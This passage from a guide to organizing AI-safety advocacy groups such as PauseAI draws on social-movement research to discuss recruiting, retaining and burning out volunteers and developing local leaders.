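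Neutral language alone can't keep a cause nonpartisan, because a group doesn't control who takes it up. People who agree on AI may also support different candidates, so an alliance that can march together may have to stay out of elections. In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed her opponent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

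### Warning signs

A demand is too vague if a group's own volunteers describe it differently. The nuclear freeze was easy to describe, since it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. "Slow down AI" is unclear until someone adds who must slow down, which systems count and who will check. A short slogan is fine as long as the group has also worked out a detailed version and decided which changes would make it meaningless. The Freeze campaign had little say once members of Congress began amending its resolution, so AI groups could publish their minimum terms before a friendly legislator starts drafting a bill.

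A group should also decide in advance which partial gains it will claim. Meyer advises organizers to celebrate results that fall far short of their demands, because movements that recognize only total victory will always be disappointed. This advice helps keep people going, but following it can lead a campaign to mistake a change of tone for a change of policy. If a company promises to slow down, volunteers can ask what it will stop doing and how outsiders would know. If nobody can answer, the group has gained a statement it can quote later and should keep campaigning.

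A movement has chosen the wrong route if most of its work targets people who can neither deliver the demand nor influence those who can. Vermont's town meetings couldn't sign a treaty, but the Freeze campaign used them as a step toward influencing Congress and the White House, and the administration was watching. Local AI campaigns need a similar connection to national policymakers, for instance by taking a council vote to the area's member of Congress.

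Bad alliances tend to become apparent at joint events, when speakers never mention the shared demand or one partner's members stop coming. PauseAI watches for supporters who describe themselves as against technology, chapters whose messages drift, and opponents who quote its own material to argue that the West will pause while China wins. Organisers can check for partisanship by counting the endorsers whom the other party's voters would trust. If there are none, they should recruit some before the next bill, since few politicians like to join a cause already associated with their opponents.

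## Recruiting volunteers

Once a group has settled on a demand, it needs volunteers to work toward that demand. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down, but people who agree with a cause rarely do anything about it. The best-known study of why examined the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles.

### From agreeing to taking part

In October 1983 about 550,000 people marched in The Hague to keep American cruise missiles out of the Netherlands. The social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of one Dutch town about the march and published their results in 1987. They divided participation into four steps: sympathizing with the cause, hearing about the march from the movement, wanting to go, and getting past obstacles such as work or illness.

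According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, 74% of the people in the study opposed the missiles and 4% marched. Klandermans later gave rough fractions for the steps in between. The movement had reached about three-quarters of its sympathizers. About one in six of those wanted to march, and fewer than half of that group did. The biggest loss was therefore among sympathizers who had heard about the march but didn't want to join it. They made up nearly half the town.

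The demonstration in The Hague drew almost 4% of the Dutch population, so a movement can hold one of the largest demonstrations in its country's history even if about 95% of its sympathizers don't attend.

The study also found that flyers, posters and advertisements reached more people than friends did, but knowing someone who planned to go did much more to make people want to go. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Patterns of Mobilisation*, point out that nobody the movement had failed to reach took part. The marchers didn't need to expect victory, because they thought the march would push their government to work against the arms race even if it didn't stop the missiles. That is encouraging for AI groups, which can't honestly promise that a march will produce a treaty.

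Even people who intend to sign a petition often don't. Oegema and Klandermans later studied a Dutch petition against the same missiles. Of the people who intended to sign, 18% had changed their minds several months later, and 15% of the rest never signed, so the petition lost about 30% of its intended signers. Many of them were only weakly committed, but they also tended to lack support from the people around them or contact with others who had signed.

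After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, residents formed a group to keep the plant closed and monitor the cleanup. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part. When researchers asked the others why, 26% said they didn't know the group existed, 8% said nobody had invited them, and just 4% denied that the problem was serious. Economists call such people free riders because they would benefit from a victory without helping to win it, but the name is unfair to those who had never heard of the group.

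### The same steps for an AI group

An imaginary American town of 100,000 adults can illustrate what these steps could mean for an AI group. *Join the movement to keep humans in control of AI*, the home page of Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators, cites a September 2026 poll by the progressive polling organization Data for Progress. In that poll, 68% of respondents backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. This is probably a high estimate of how many people sympathize, because a campaign has reason to choose a favorable poll and saying yes to a pollster commits respondents to nothing.

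| Step | Dutch town, share of residents | AI group, number of people | Basis for the AI number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathize | 74% | 68,000 | Poll cited by Team Human |
| Hear from the group about an event | 55–60% | 1,360 | Assumption: the group reaches 2% of sympathizers |
| Want to go | About 10% | 68 | Assumption: one in twenty of those reached |
| Go | 4% | 27 | Assumption: two in five of those who want to, close to the Dutch rate |

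The assumed reach is low because the Dutch campaign could work through churches, unions and political parties, while an AI chapter may have only a dozen members. The assumed motivation is lower than the Dutch one in six because AI is probably less important to most Americans than the missiles were to the Dutch. Even so, the estimate of 27 people may be too high. The London march in November 2026 drew at most 1,000 people in a city with about 7 million adults, or about 14 for every 100,000 adults.

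On these assumptions, the group loses more than 66,000 sympathizers because it never reaches them. It loses about 1,300 more because they don't want to come, and about 40 who want to come but don't. Failing to reach people would remain the main cause of loss until the group reached about half of its sympathizers. After that, the main cause would be lack of motivation, as it was in the Dutch town.

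The step that loses the most people isn't necessarily the best one to work on, though. Because the shares multiply, doubling any of the last three would double turnout, so the group should work on whichever is easiest to double. But persuading every remaining resident to support a pause would raise turnout by less than half. A chapter with a free Saturday should usually use it to invite people who already agree. This supports PauseAI UK's decision to leave mass persuasion to other organizations and concentrate on organizing people who are already concerned.

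The steps also affect one another. A thousand flyers might double a group's reach but hardly change its turnout, since people who get a flyer are less likely to want to go than people whose friend is going. A personal invitation helps with both steps.

News coverage can reach people that organizers can't. On February 15, 2003, people in many countries marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. Walgrave and Klandermans surveyed marchers in eight countries and found that half of them neither belonged to the organizations behind the marches nor knew anyone who did. In the United States and Britain, the figure was 62%. These people may still have come with friends, and the survey included only people who turned up, so it can't show what kept others away. The turnout may also have depended on the fact that a war was about to start.

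The small turnout at Trazzi's San Francisco march in September 2026 suggests that heavy news coverage alone doesn't bring many people out at two days' notice.

### Who joins

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organizations brought college students, most of them white and from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The sociologist Doug McAdam later used the applications for this project, known as Freedom Summer, to compare 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew. The two groups had expressed about equally strong belief in the cause when they applied, but the people who went had closer ties to other volunteers, belonged to more organizations and had more civil rights experience.

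According to *Micromobilization*, 90% of those who went had already been active in a movement or civic organization, a higher share than among those who withdrew. They also had unusually few work and family commitments. Only 22% had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off, while only 2% had children.

Freedom Summer, where Klansmen murdered three of the project's workers in June, was far more dangerous than handing out flyers about AI, but social ties matter for safer activities too. In *Sociological Perspectives on Social Psychology* (Cook, Fine and House, 1995), David Snow and Pamela Oliver call the influence of existing ties probably the most firmly established finding in research on collective behavior. It holds for religious movements, peace marches and even riots. They also note exceptions. Some people with no ties to a movement join anyway, and at Berkeley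 so many students knew activists that a student's own connections no longer predicted who would go to Mississippi. People interested in AI risk may now be similarly well connected in parts of San Francisco and London, but a new chapter in a smaller city will have to make the connections itself.

Recruits don't necessarily arrive with firm beliefs. For *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and found that many had been undecided about abortion when they first took part, and some had called themselves pro-choice. Typically they met someone in the movement when their lives were changing, for example after a move or a new baby. They then went to an event, and their convictions grew as they took part. *Micromobilization* describes a similar pattern among 34 women activists. Only eight had joined on their own initiative.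 Many said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of these women the change came after they had met other members.

This isn't universal. The sociologist Kristin Luker found that anti-abortion activists were more likely than their opponents to have sought out the movement themselves. Still, a group that invites only people who already accept the whole argument about superintelligence is probably missing some people who would have volunteered.

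A group should still tell such people what they are joining. PauseAI gives its local organizers a sample email for professors to forward to students. The email describes educational events and policies against dangerous misuse of AI, but it never mentions a pause except in the organization's name. A student who comes because of an interest in AI policy may feel misled at the first meeting, which adding a sentence about the pause to the email would prevent.

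PauseAI UK says that a large fraction of its members had never done grassroots advocacy. It considers this a strength, because newcomers interest journalists and make the group more appealing to people who don't usually take part in politics. Clare Saunders, Brian Doherty and Graeme Hayes surveyed people at Extinction Rebellion's climate protests in London in 2019 and found that they were more likely to be new to protesting than environmental activists usually are, though most were highly educated.

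McAdam's results suggest that newcomers may also be more likely to drop out before doing anything difficult. But McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later found that past membership predicted joining only when people saw themselves as activists and those around them reinforced that identity. Newcomers can acquire both the identity and the support. For a first march, having someone to go with probably matters more than previous experience.

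### Whether AI progress will bring recruits

PauseAI UK expects to grow mainly because of AI progress. It imagines that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry, and PauseAI's name makes the group easy for them to find.

This may describe how people become concerned, but many people already agree with the AI groups. In 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow down AI development. The 68% in the 2026 poll answered a different question, so the two numbers don't show a decline. But they also don't suggest that support grew much over those three years, even though AI improved enormously. If AI progress is going to fill meetings, it will have to do so mainly by making the issue matter more to people relative to other issues, which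 is called raising its salience.

Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. He thinks opinion is already shifting quickly and expects AI incidents to make people suddenly more worried. That is plausible, but it differs from PauseAI UK's model. Progress in AI is fairly steady, while incidents are irregular and the attention they bring may not last. A group that expects incidents to bring recruits needs people ready to welcome many newcomers at short notice, and useful work for volunteers in the quiet months.

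PauseAI UK's experience also counts against AI progress as the main driver. Its protest in February 2025 was unusually small, even though AI was still improving that winter. The group's director said that he had been busy and had put much less work into organizing it, and that attendance always depends strongly on that work. Most likely, AI progress increases the number of worried people, and the organizers' work determines how many of them turn up.

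Greater worry could even keep some people at home. *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) explains that fear tends to make people hold back, while anger moves them to protest. People are more likely to be angry if they feel able to change something, and afraid if they feel powerless. A talk that ends with the chance of extinction may therefore leave its audience frightened and idle, unless the speaker also suggests something they can do that they think might help.

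Klandermans adds that people who expect a small turnout lose interest in going, which helps keep the turnout small. If organizers exaggerate the expected numbers, people will notice when few show up. Organizers can more honestly tell someone that six people from her neighborhood are going and will meet at the station.

### Who asks, for what and how soon

The first invitation should come from someone the person knows, if possible. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) describes such a request as a key factor in whether people take part. It draws a comparison with shopping, where research has found that friends' recommendations influence buyers much more than advertisements do. PauseAI tells its local organizers to start with friends, classmates and coworkers, who often make the best volunteers.

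An organizer's friends tend to resemble the organizer, so a chapter that starts among AI researchers can easily remain a group of AI researchers. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on social ties suggests a way to recruit more widely. News travels between circles of friends mostly through acquaintances, though close friends are better at getting one another to act. So each new member can invite people from a workplace, choir or school that no other member belongs to, and go to the event with them.

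Organizers can recruit faster through existing organizations. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 became a mass protest because local clergy recruited whole congregations at once. PauseAI suggests approaching climate groups, unions and AI safety discussion groups with a specific request, such as ten minutes at their next meeting. Klandermans warns that a partner may use the campaign for its own ends, or that its leaders may refuse to cooperate. A new network takes more effort to build, but organizers can rely on it more.

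A new volunteer's first task should be small, specific and soon. PauseAI's example is an invitation to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. An online signature is easier still. Team Human asks for a name, an email address and a postal code, then offers a link to further actions. The creators behind it have more than 300 million subscribers in total, though many people must subscribe to more than one. A campaign like this can reach far more people than any chapter could, but most who sign will not have met anyone else involved, so the next request should be to join other people in person.

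PauseAI UK recruits protesters through conferences and talks. It finds that people sign up for these more readily than for a protest, so it holds the two at around the same time and asks people who register for one to register for the other. *Micromobilization* describes a similar pattern, in which people usually go to meetings before they try anything riskier. But people who pay attention to AI conferences are already interested, so this method is better at turning sympathizers into protesters than at finding new sympathizers.

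Groups lose people who have already decided to come because of small practical obstacles. PauseAI warns that a surprising number of new members give up if they can't find the group's table inside a building. A sign, a photograph of the entrance and a phone number that someone answers are simple remedies. Parents may need a meeting that ends before their children's bedtime, or one where children are welcome.

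PauseAI recommends meeting new volunteers one to one early on, but its guide sets no deadline for first contact. A call within two days is a sensible rule. People often sign up when something in the news has upset them, and the petition study shows how many fail to act on their good intentions when no one follows up. The caller can ask what made the person sign up, invite them to one event and offer to meet them at the door. At the one-to-one meeting, the organizer finds out what the volunteer likes doing and agrees on a next step with them.

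At twenty minutes a call, phoning all of PauseAI's roughly 200 applicants a month would take about 67 hours, which is less than half of one full-time job, and chapters could share the calls. Each applicant needs one person responsible for calling them, because volunteers who share a list can each assume that someone else has already called.

### Signs that recruiting is failing

The most common sign that recruitment is failing is a mailing list that grows while the same few people come to every meeting. Some gap between the number of supporters and the number of active volunteers is normal. In early 2026, PauseAI UK had about 100 people who would fairly reliably come to an event, and about 20 who spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work. The group should worry if the same 20 people are doing that work a year later and nobody has joined them.

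Organizers can see where recruitment is failing by counting people at each step. Each month, they need to know how many new contacts the group gained, how many of them someone spoke to, how many came to a first event, and who invited them. If there are few new contacts, the group isn't reaching enough people. PauseAI advises groups in that position to ask friends for introductions, hand out flyers somewhere busier, improve their pitch, and write to more organizations, including some with only a loose connection to AI. If there are plenty of new contacts but few turn up, organizers may be calling them too late, or the first task may be too demanding.

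Sometimes people turn up and find nothing to do. PauseAI suggests a second one-to-one meeting with anyone who has no clear role, and more time at the end of group meetings for each person to say what they will do before the next meeting. If nearly every newcomer is a friend of the founder, the group will stop growing once the founder has no more friends to invite, so other members need to invite people too.

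Recruiting in a single burst is another common mistake. PauseAI advises chapters to recruit throughout the year, since some volunteers will leave however well the group treats them.

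## Keeping volunteers

A group grows only if its recruits stay for a while. A chapter that gains and loses twenty people every month doesn't grow, and its organizers spend much of their time explaining the same things to newcomers.

### What a monthly retention rate implies

Suppose R people join each month, and a share s of active volunteers stays from one month to the next. A group with N active volunteers this month will have sN + R next month. It stops growing when N = sN + R, or N = R/(1−s). The average volunteer stays for 1/(1−s) months.

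If 20 people join a group each month and 20% of its volunteers leave each month, the group settles at 100 people, and the average stay is five months. If 10% leave each month, it settles at 200, and the average stay is ten months. Cutting the monthly loss rate from 20% to 10% therefore increases the group's size as much as doubling recruitment to 40 people a month.

Doubling recruitment works faster, though. A group of 100 would reach 150 in about three months that way, and in about seven by halving its losses. But the group that halves its losses ends up with volunteers who have been around twice as long on average, and it has half as many newcomers to train. Recruiting is therefore better for organizers who need a crowd next month, while keeping existing volunteers is better for those who need people who can still be meeting the same legislator in two years.

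The formula assumes everyone is equally likely to leave, but newcomers tend to leave faster, if only because the least committed people go first. Suppose half of the newcomers leave after a month, and 90% of everyone else stays each month. With twenty recruits a month, the group would level off at 120. Halving the losses among newcomers would raise that to 170, and halving the later losses would raise it to 220. So a good welcome isn't enough, although a bad first month is probably easier to fix than whatever drives people away in their second year.

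The formula also assumes that people join at a steady rate. *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles* (Walgrave, Botetzagias and colleagues, 2006), a study of people who kept protesting against the Iraq war, points out that joining and leaving can balance out, but that people can also come and go in waves. If a trigger event brings in 200 people at once, about 52 of them will remain after six months at 80% monthly retention, and about 106 at 90%. The group's overall retention rate will probably fall after such a surge, even if the organizers work as well as before, because so many of its members are new. It is better to track each month's recruits separately.

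None of the AI groups seems to have published a retention rate. The wider field of AI safety, where most people are paid, may also neglect retention. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), an essay by someone who spent the summer at an office shared by many of the main organizations, questions whether the field thinks as carefully about what happens to people after they join as about recruiting them.

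### What volunteers get in return

People volunteer for several reasons at once. *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers* (Clary, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) sorts these reasons into six motives: acting on one's values, learning, being with friends or pleasing them, helping one's career, escaping guilt or personal troubles, and feeling better about oneself. In the paper's questionnaire, the Volunteer Functions Inventory, people rate 30 possible reasons from 1 to 7, five for each motive.

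They then tested whether volunteers are more satisfied when they get the benefits they wanted. The first test involved 61 volunteers, with an average age of 70, at an Indiana hospital. Those who had wanted a particular benefit and got it were generally more satisfied than the others four months later, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the motives, acting on values and feeling better about oneself. The second test followed 369 business students whose course required 40 hours of community service. The pattern held for all six motives, and the students who got what they wanted also thought they were more likely to be volunteering up to five years later.

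The students' answers suggest that the benefits of volunteering mattered about as much to people who hadn't been looking for them, so matching tasks to motives may matter less than organizers often think. Among students who cared a lot about acting on their values, those who got to do so rated their satisfaction at 6.57 out of 7, compared with 5.65 for those who didn't. Among students who cared less, the ratings were 6.17 and 5.16. A worthwhile, well-run task probably helps nearly everyone, and asking about motives helps an organizer choose between good tasks.

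Saying you will keep volunteering is also different from doing it, as Clary and colleagues acknowledge. The psychologists Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder followed 116 AIDS volunteers for two and a half years to measure how long they stayed. Volunteers with stronger motives stayed longer. Those with a helpful disposition were more satisfied, but this disposition had no direct effect on how long they stayed. Surprisingly, people with less social support stayed longer, possibly because they had fewer other places to find it.

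Later researchers have disagreed about whether satisfied volunteers stay longer. Some dissatisfied volunteers stay for years but give fewer hours, so a group that counts only who has quit will miss them.

One PauseAI volunteer who commented on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had never done advocacy before and felt unsuited to it "both temperamentally and skill-wise". The work also lacked the clear measurements of the volunteer's day job in IT automation, but the volunteer continued because it seemed an effective way to help with a neglected problem. The chapter was still working out how to track the results of its actions, so an organizer could ask someone with an automation background to build the tracking system.

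### Activists who stayed for decades

For *Persistent Pacifism* (1998), Wehr and Downton interviewed thirty long-term peace activists. These people thought of themselves as activists, felt bonded to a group and had made peace work part of their everyday lives. They had also found ways to handle criticism and competing responsibilities. Some adapted their careers to their activism, and some took short breaks.

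Driscoll (2020), in *When Ignoring the News and Going Hiking Can Help*, interviewed thirty environmental activists in Southern California who had been active for at least ten years. Many spent time in nature to recover. They deliberately ignored the parts of the problem they couldn't affect, concentrated on what they could control, and expected change to be slow. Several were as frustrated as people who quit. One woman said she never stopped thinking about how to make things better or keep them from getting worse.

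Both studies include only people who stayed, so those who quit may have gone hiking just as often. Driscoll acknowledges that he can't tell whether these habits keep people active.

The sociologist Sharon Nepstad studied a movement whose members had much stronger reasons to quit. Plowshares activists, many of them Catholics, risk years in prison by breaking into weapons sites, hammering on the equipment and waiting for the police. Nepstad found that the American movement survived because its leaders built communities around it. Members prayed and held rituals together, which reminded them why they had joined. The communities also gave money and emotional support and helped look after families, so that people weren't forced out when they had children or their spouse was in jail. Her later book compared the movement in six countries, using 54 surveys and 35 interviews, according to Times Higher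 Education's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement*. Comparing countries gives her a better chance of finding out what mattered than interviewing only people who stayed.

AI volunteers can copy the practical help that other movements give their members, even though few of them live together or share a religion and most risk little more than an awkward conversation. A chapter can pay for a babysitter or drive someone home after a meeting, which deals with the kind of obstacle that makes people drop out when their lives get busier. Chapters can also organize meals and parties. PauseAI UK held social events throughout 2025, including one for the launch of a book about AI risk, because it thinks a sense of community keeps people involved for months and years. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic where activists and people from AI companies shared chips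 and cookies and discussed how to prevent the collapse of civilization.

People can also lose a community by campaigning. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an advocate of a pause describes breaking with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. The advocate compares the movement to an extended family and writes of "a lot of emotional damage" from having to choose between its members and doing the right thing. Someone who joins a protest group against the wishes of friends or colleagues needs to make friends in it fairly soon.

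### People who leave and return

Volunteers who leave sometimes come back. *Patterns of Protest* (Corrigall-Brown, 2011) combines surveys that questioned the same Americans repeatedly with life histories of people from four movements. Two-thirds of Americans say they have belonged to a movement, attended a protest or done some similar political activity, so most activism comes from people who don't devote their lives to it.

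She describes four paths. Some people persist, some move to another organization or cause, some stop for a while and return, and some leave activism for good. One reviewer concluded from the book that moving and pausing are more common than leaving for good. Bert Klandermans had found similar groups in the Dutch peace movement as it declined. Simiti lists his names for them: "persisters", who stayed, "shifters", who took up other causes, and "terminators", who gave up politics.

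A volunteer who leaves an AI group is a loss to that group, but not necessarily to the movement. A student who leaves PauseAI to work for ControlAI is still helping. A parent who stops when a baby arrives may come back two years later already knowing the arguments, which makes her much easier to recruit than a stranger. Former volunteers are therefore worth an occasional friendly message, especially after a trigger event or in a quiet year, when few new people are joining.

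### Burnout

Paul Gorski, a George Mason University researcher who has studied burnout in several movements, describes it as a chronic condition in which once highly committed people become so exhausted that they can no longer campaign effectively (*Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists*, George Mason University, 2016). He distinguishes this from having a bad day. Volunteers also leave for reasons other than burnout, such as moving to another city.

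Gorski and two colleagues interviewed 17 American animal rights activists about what had caused their burnout. Some causes came from the activists themselves, such as feeling so personally responsible that they did too much. Others came from their organizations' culture, infighting, and the way groups marginalized some members. In an earlier study of activists in education, which The Society Pages summarizes, Gorski and Cher Chen found that people felt guilty about looking after themselves or even talking about burnout, because their movement admired martyrdom. Activists of color also experienced racism within the movement, which made them burn out sooner.

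These studies are small and can't show how common burnout is or which cause matters most, but participants repeatedly blamed the way activists treated one another. Organizers have more control over that than over how frustrating AI companies are. They can keep one volunteer from running every event, and they can deal with a feud before people start avoiding meetings. Quarrels over who holds power are especially tiring because volunteers gave up their free time to work on something else.

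Internal conflict has already damaged AI groups. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI lost momentum after its co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared following an alleged assault on another leader. People who knew Kirchner said he had seemed strained by his belief that AI would soon end human life. Outsiders can't tell how much that strain contributed, and millions of people hold frightening beliefs without harming anyone. But a group whose members believe this needs somebody who will notice when one of them is in trouble.

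AI groups could also develop a culture of self-sacrifice. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that a 22-year-old named Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on December 2, 2026. Most AI activists are much more cautious than their warnings would suggest, a gap Pho discusses. Organizers should be careful about how they praise a hunger strike, even if people admire it, because a volunteer who hears that the most committed person has stopped eating may feel she has no right to a weekend off.

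### Expecting extinction within a few years

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon has an unusual reason to overwork. If the world might end in 2028, rest can seem irresponsible and saving energy for 2035 pointless. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who expects extinction within two years, helped organize an emergency protest in September 2026, gives talks and hands out leaflets. Huck reports that she also believes there is still time to change course. Such work would be hard to do without that belief.

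*Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an essay by an organizer at PauseAI US, describes people who keep telling themselves "I only have to do this for 3 years". The organizer thinks some of them become so exhausted that they start to see an advantage in dying. Newcomers in this state often get impatient with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and hope for a viral video instead. They accuse the organizer of not taking the danger seriously because PauseAI US plans three to six years ahead.

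One commenter asked whether this means giving up on the possibility that dangerous AI arrives sooner. The reply was that people who panic about short deadlines may not be doing any real work to meet them. That is a bit unfair to those who are, but pacing makes sense even for someone who expects dangerous AI within two years. A volunteer who works 30 hours a week and burns out after four months gives about 520 hours. At 8 hours a week for two years, she would give more than 800.

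The best numbers on how people cope come from paid staff and others who work on these problems as a career. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and discussed the results with 80,000 Hours in 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had experienced some burnout and 56% felt guilt. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of the strain. Therapists who treat people in these fields described clients who lived in a constant low-grade state of emergency and compulsively checked the news.

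People who are struggling may have been more likely to answer the survey, and fear of extinction may not be the main cause of their problems. Half of the postdoctoral researchers in a survey by the journal *Nature* had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, and most of them weren't working to prevent human extinction. Long hours and competition for status can exhaust people in any field. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said that she works hard partly because she wants people to admire her for it. Volunteers with other jobs may feel less of this pressure, or they may have two sets of demands to meet.

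Acting on a fear can make it easier to live with. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 students about climate change. Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their thinking and emotions tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action. It was not weaker among those who took individual action, such as changing what they bought. The students answered only one survey, so it is also possible that those who were coping better had more energy for activism.

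The founder of PauseAI's Phoenix group gives a similar account. After months of growing anxiety about extinction, the founder broke down sobbing one evening and decided to start a local group, beginning with flyers. Most people who took one were friendly. The founder still thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon, but now feels anxious mainly about ordinary things like preparing talks, and advises others to act, to use normal treatments for anxiety and grief, and to put getting well first in a crisis. However, people who tried activism and felt worse are less likely to write about it.

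Long-serving environmentalists tend to distrust doom as a motivation. One activist Driscoll interviewed had met many people driven by doomsday scenarios and called being driven that way "a recipe for an ulcer".

A group can also lose volunteers after a deadline passes. Valentine (2025) proposes in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. AI has advanced too much since 2025 for the comparison to be easy, but speakers can still prepare volunteers for a failed forecast by giving a range of dates and explaining why a pause would be worth having under all of them. They should also be wary of encouraging students to drop out because of a forecast.

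Nobody seems to have followed AI-risk volunteers over time, so we don't know whether those who expect extinction soon burn out faster, stay longer or simply work more. A large chapter could start to find out with little effort by asking newcomers when they expect dangerous AI, why they joined and whether they have friends in the group, then recording who is still active a year later.

### From the first month to the last

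No one has tested a retention program on AI volunteers, so this advice is a reasonable guess based on other movements. In the first month, a newcomer should do something useful with another person and get to know at least two people besides whoever invited her. Having company makes the hardest early tasks easier. In one PauseAI chapter, an experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting with a politician or talk it over with her afterwards. Volunteers who don't feel ready can ask somebody else to meet the politician for them. At the end of the month, an organizer can ask the newcomer what she enjoyed, what felt pointless and whether she wants to do more or less.

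A volunteer's role should have limits. A task like "run our social media" has no end, so a conscientious person will either do too much or feel guilty. If the task is "write two posts a week until the end of March, about three hours' work", she can finish it and feel that she has succeeded. The organizer should then ask whether she wants to continue, and accept a no. Some people will want more responsibility by then, and a leadership role can be another reason to stay. Every important task also needs a second person who knows how to do it, so that volunteers can go on vacation.

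Social time works better as a habit than as a reward after a big event. A chapter can eat together after its monthly meeting and talk about something other than extinction for at least part of the evening. If all the socializing happens in bars late at night, parents and people who don't drink will miss it.

Volunteers find it easier to take breaks when breaks are normal. An organizer can schedule two quiet weeks after every major protest and agree on a check-in date with anyone who steps back, so that a break doesn't lead to someone quietly leaving. Leaders need to take breaks too. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI talks about burnout and meditation retreats in the For Humanity podcast episode *Can't We Just Pause AI?*, which may make it easier for his volunteers to mention their own limits.

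When a volunteer leaves, a short conversation can show what went wrong. Someone other than their team leader should hold it, since the team leader may be the reason they left. Most people will politely say they got too busy, so it helps to ask when they first thought about leaving and what had happened that week. It also helps to ask whether they would like to hear from the group again. One answer may not mean much, but if three people in a row mention the same meeting, the organizers should look at how they run it.

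It is better to talk with a volunteer before she has decided to leave. Volunteers who are losing interest tend to answer messages more slowly, give fewer hours or stop coming to social events while still doing their tasks. Overworked volunteers are harder to spot because they look like the group's best members. They answer messages at two in the morning, take over jobs that others could do and get angry with people who do less. In either case, the organizer should call, ask how the person is and offer to take something off her list. If she seems hopeless, isn't sleeping or talks about dying, the organizer should stop discussing tasks, help her reach a doctor or a crisis line, and stay in touch while she recovers.

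## Developing volunteer leaders

A group can keep its volunteers and still lack people who can run it. If a chapter's founder books the rooms, phones the newcomers and writes the press releases, the chapter can do only as much as she has time for, and it may close when she moves away. *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, is the best-known study of how groups overcome this dependence on one person.

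### Han's twelve chapters

Han wanted to know how much a group's own choices affect whether people get involved, beyond the effects of its cause and location. She spent two years studying two national American associations whose local chapters run mostly independently. She gave them invented names because she had promised them confidentiality. People for the Environment campaigns on environmental issues, and the National Association of Doctors gets doctors and medical students involved in health reform.

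She studied three pairs of chapters in each association. She told Good Authority that she matched the chapters in each pair by issue, type of community and the sort of people who joined, but that one of the two was better at getting its people to take part. Both chapters shared the association's name and mission, so these couldn't explain the difference.

Han found three ways of working. Lone wolves try to gain influence through information, by writing legal briefs, public comments and research. Mobilizers and organizers both rely on involving many people, but mobilizers make each action as easy as possible, while organizers also try to turn some of their volunteers into leaders. These types are simplified, and few chapters used only one.

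An AI group could easily have all three. One member writes a forty-page response to a government consultation. Another emails 500 people a link for contacting their representative. A third asks a newcomer to plan the next letter-writing evening, meets her twice beforehand and talks it over with her afterwards. Only the third member is organizing in Han's sense. That work is the easiest to postpone because skipping it causes no obvious problems that week.

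### Why the most active chapters did both

The most active chapters both mobilized and organized. In *Building activism*, Brian Martin explains how the two support each other. A rally or petition serves the campaign and helps organizers find people who might be willing to do more. The organizers train some of these people, who can then bring out a bigger crowd next time. A chapter that only mobilizes has to keep finding people who are already willing to act, while one that only organizes may have skilled leaders but nobody for them to lead.

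All three high-engagement environmental chapters, and none of the low-engagement ones, held events that were both social and political, such as dinners and bike rides with a campaign purpose. At one phone bank, Han watched volunteers spend up to half an hour over snacks before they started calling. A man who finished his list early stayed to support his friends. Low-engagement chapters more often gave people work to do alone, like researching a report or maintaining the website. In a passage that Commons Library quotes, Han argues that people working alone have to find the task itself motivating, whereas people working together also feel committed to each other.

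The high-engagement chapters also let volunteers make real decisions. People who came to events helped plan them and chose how to do it. In one low-engagement chapter, a staff member spelled out each task to make it easy, which left volunteers little to decide. Two of the high-engagement chapters set up teams for a single campaign with a clear goal and an end date, while people on standing committees could drift for months or years.

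Volunteers got a lot of help in using this freedom. A doctor whom Han calls Dale began by volunteering at a phone bank. Other leaders then asked him to run one and taught him how. They also coached people emotionally and got them to reflect on what had gone well or badly, while mobilizers mostly gave technical instructions.

Commons Library describes an Australian campaign that gave its volunteers wide freedom. In 2013, Voice for Indi set out to unseat the member of parliament for a rural district. It held about fifty kitchen-table conversations with almost 500 residents. Volunteers signed a short statement of values and could then do more or less what they liked. Some raised $200 to buy flowers from a struggling florist and gave them to elderly people. The campaign's independent candidate, Cathy McGowan, won. But every volunteer knew what counted as success, which is harder to arrange when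 the goal is an international treaty.

### How strong the evidence is

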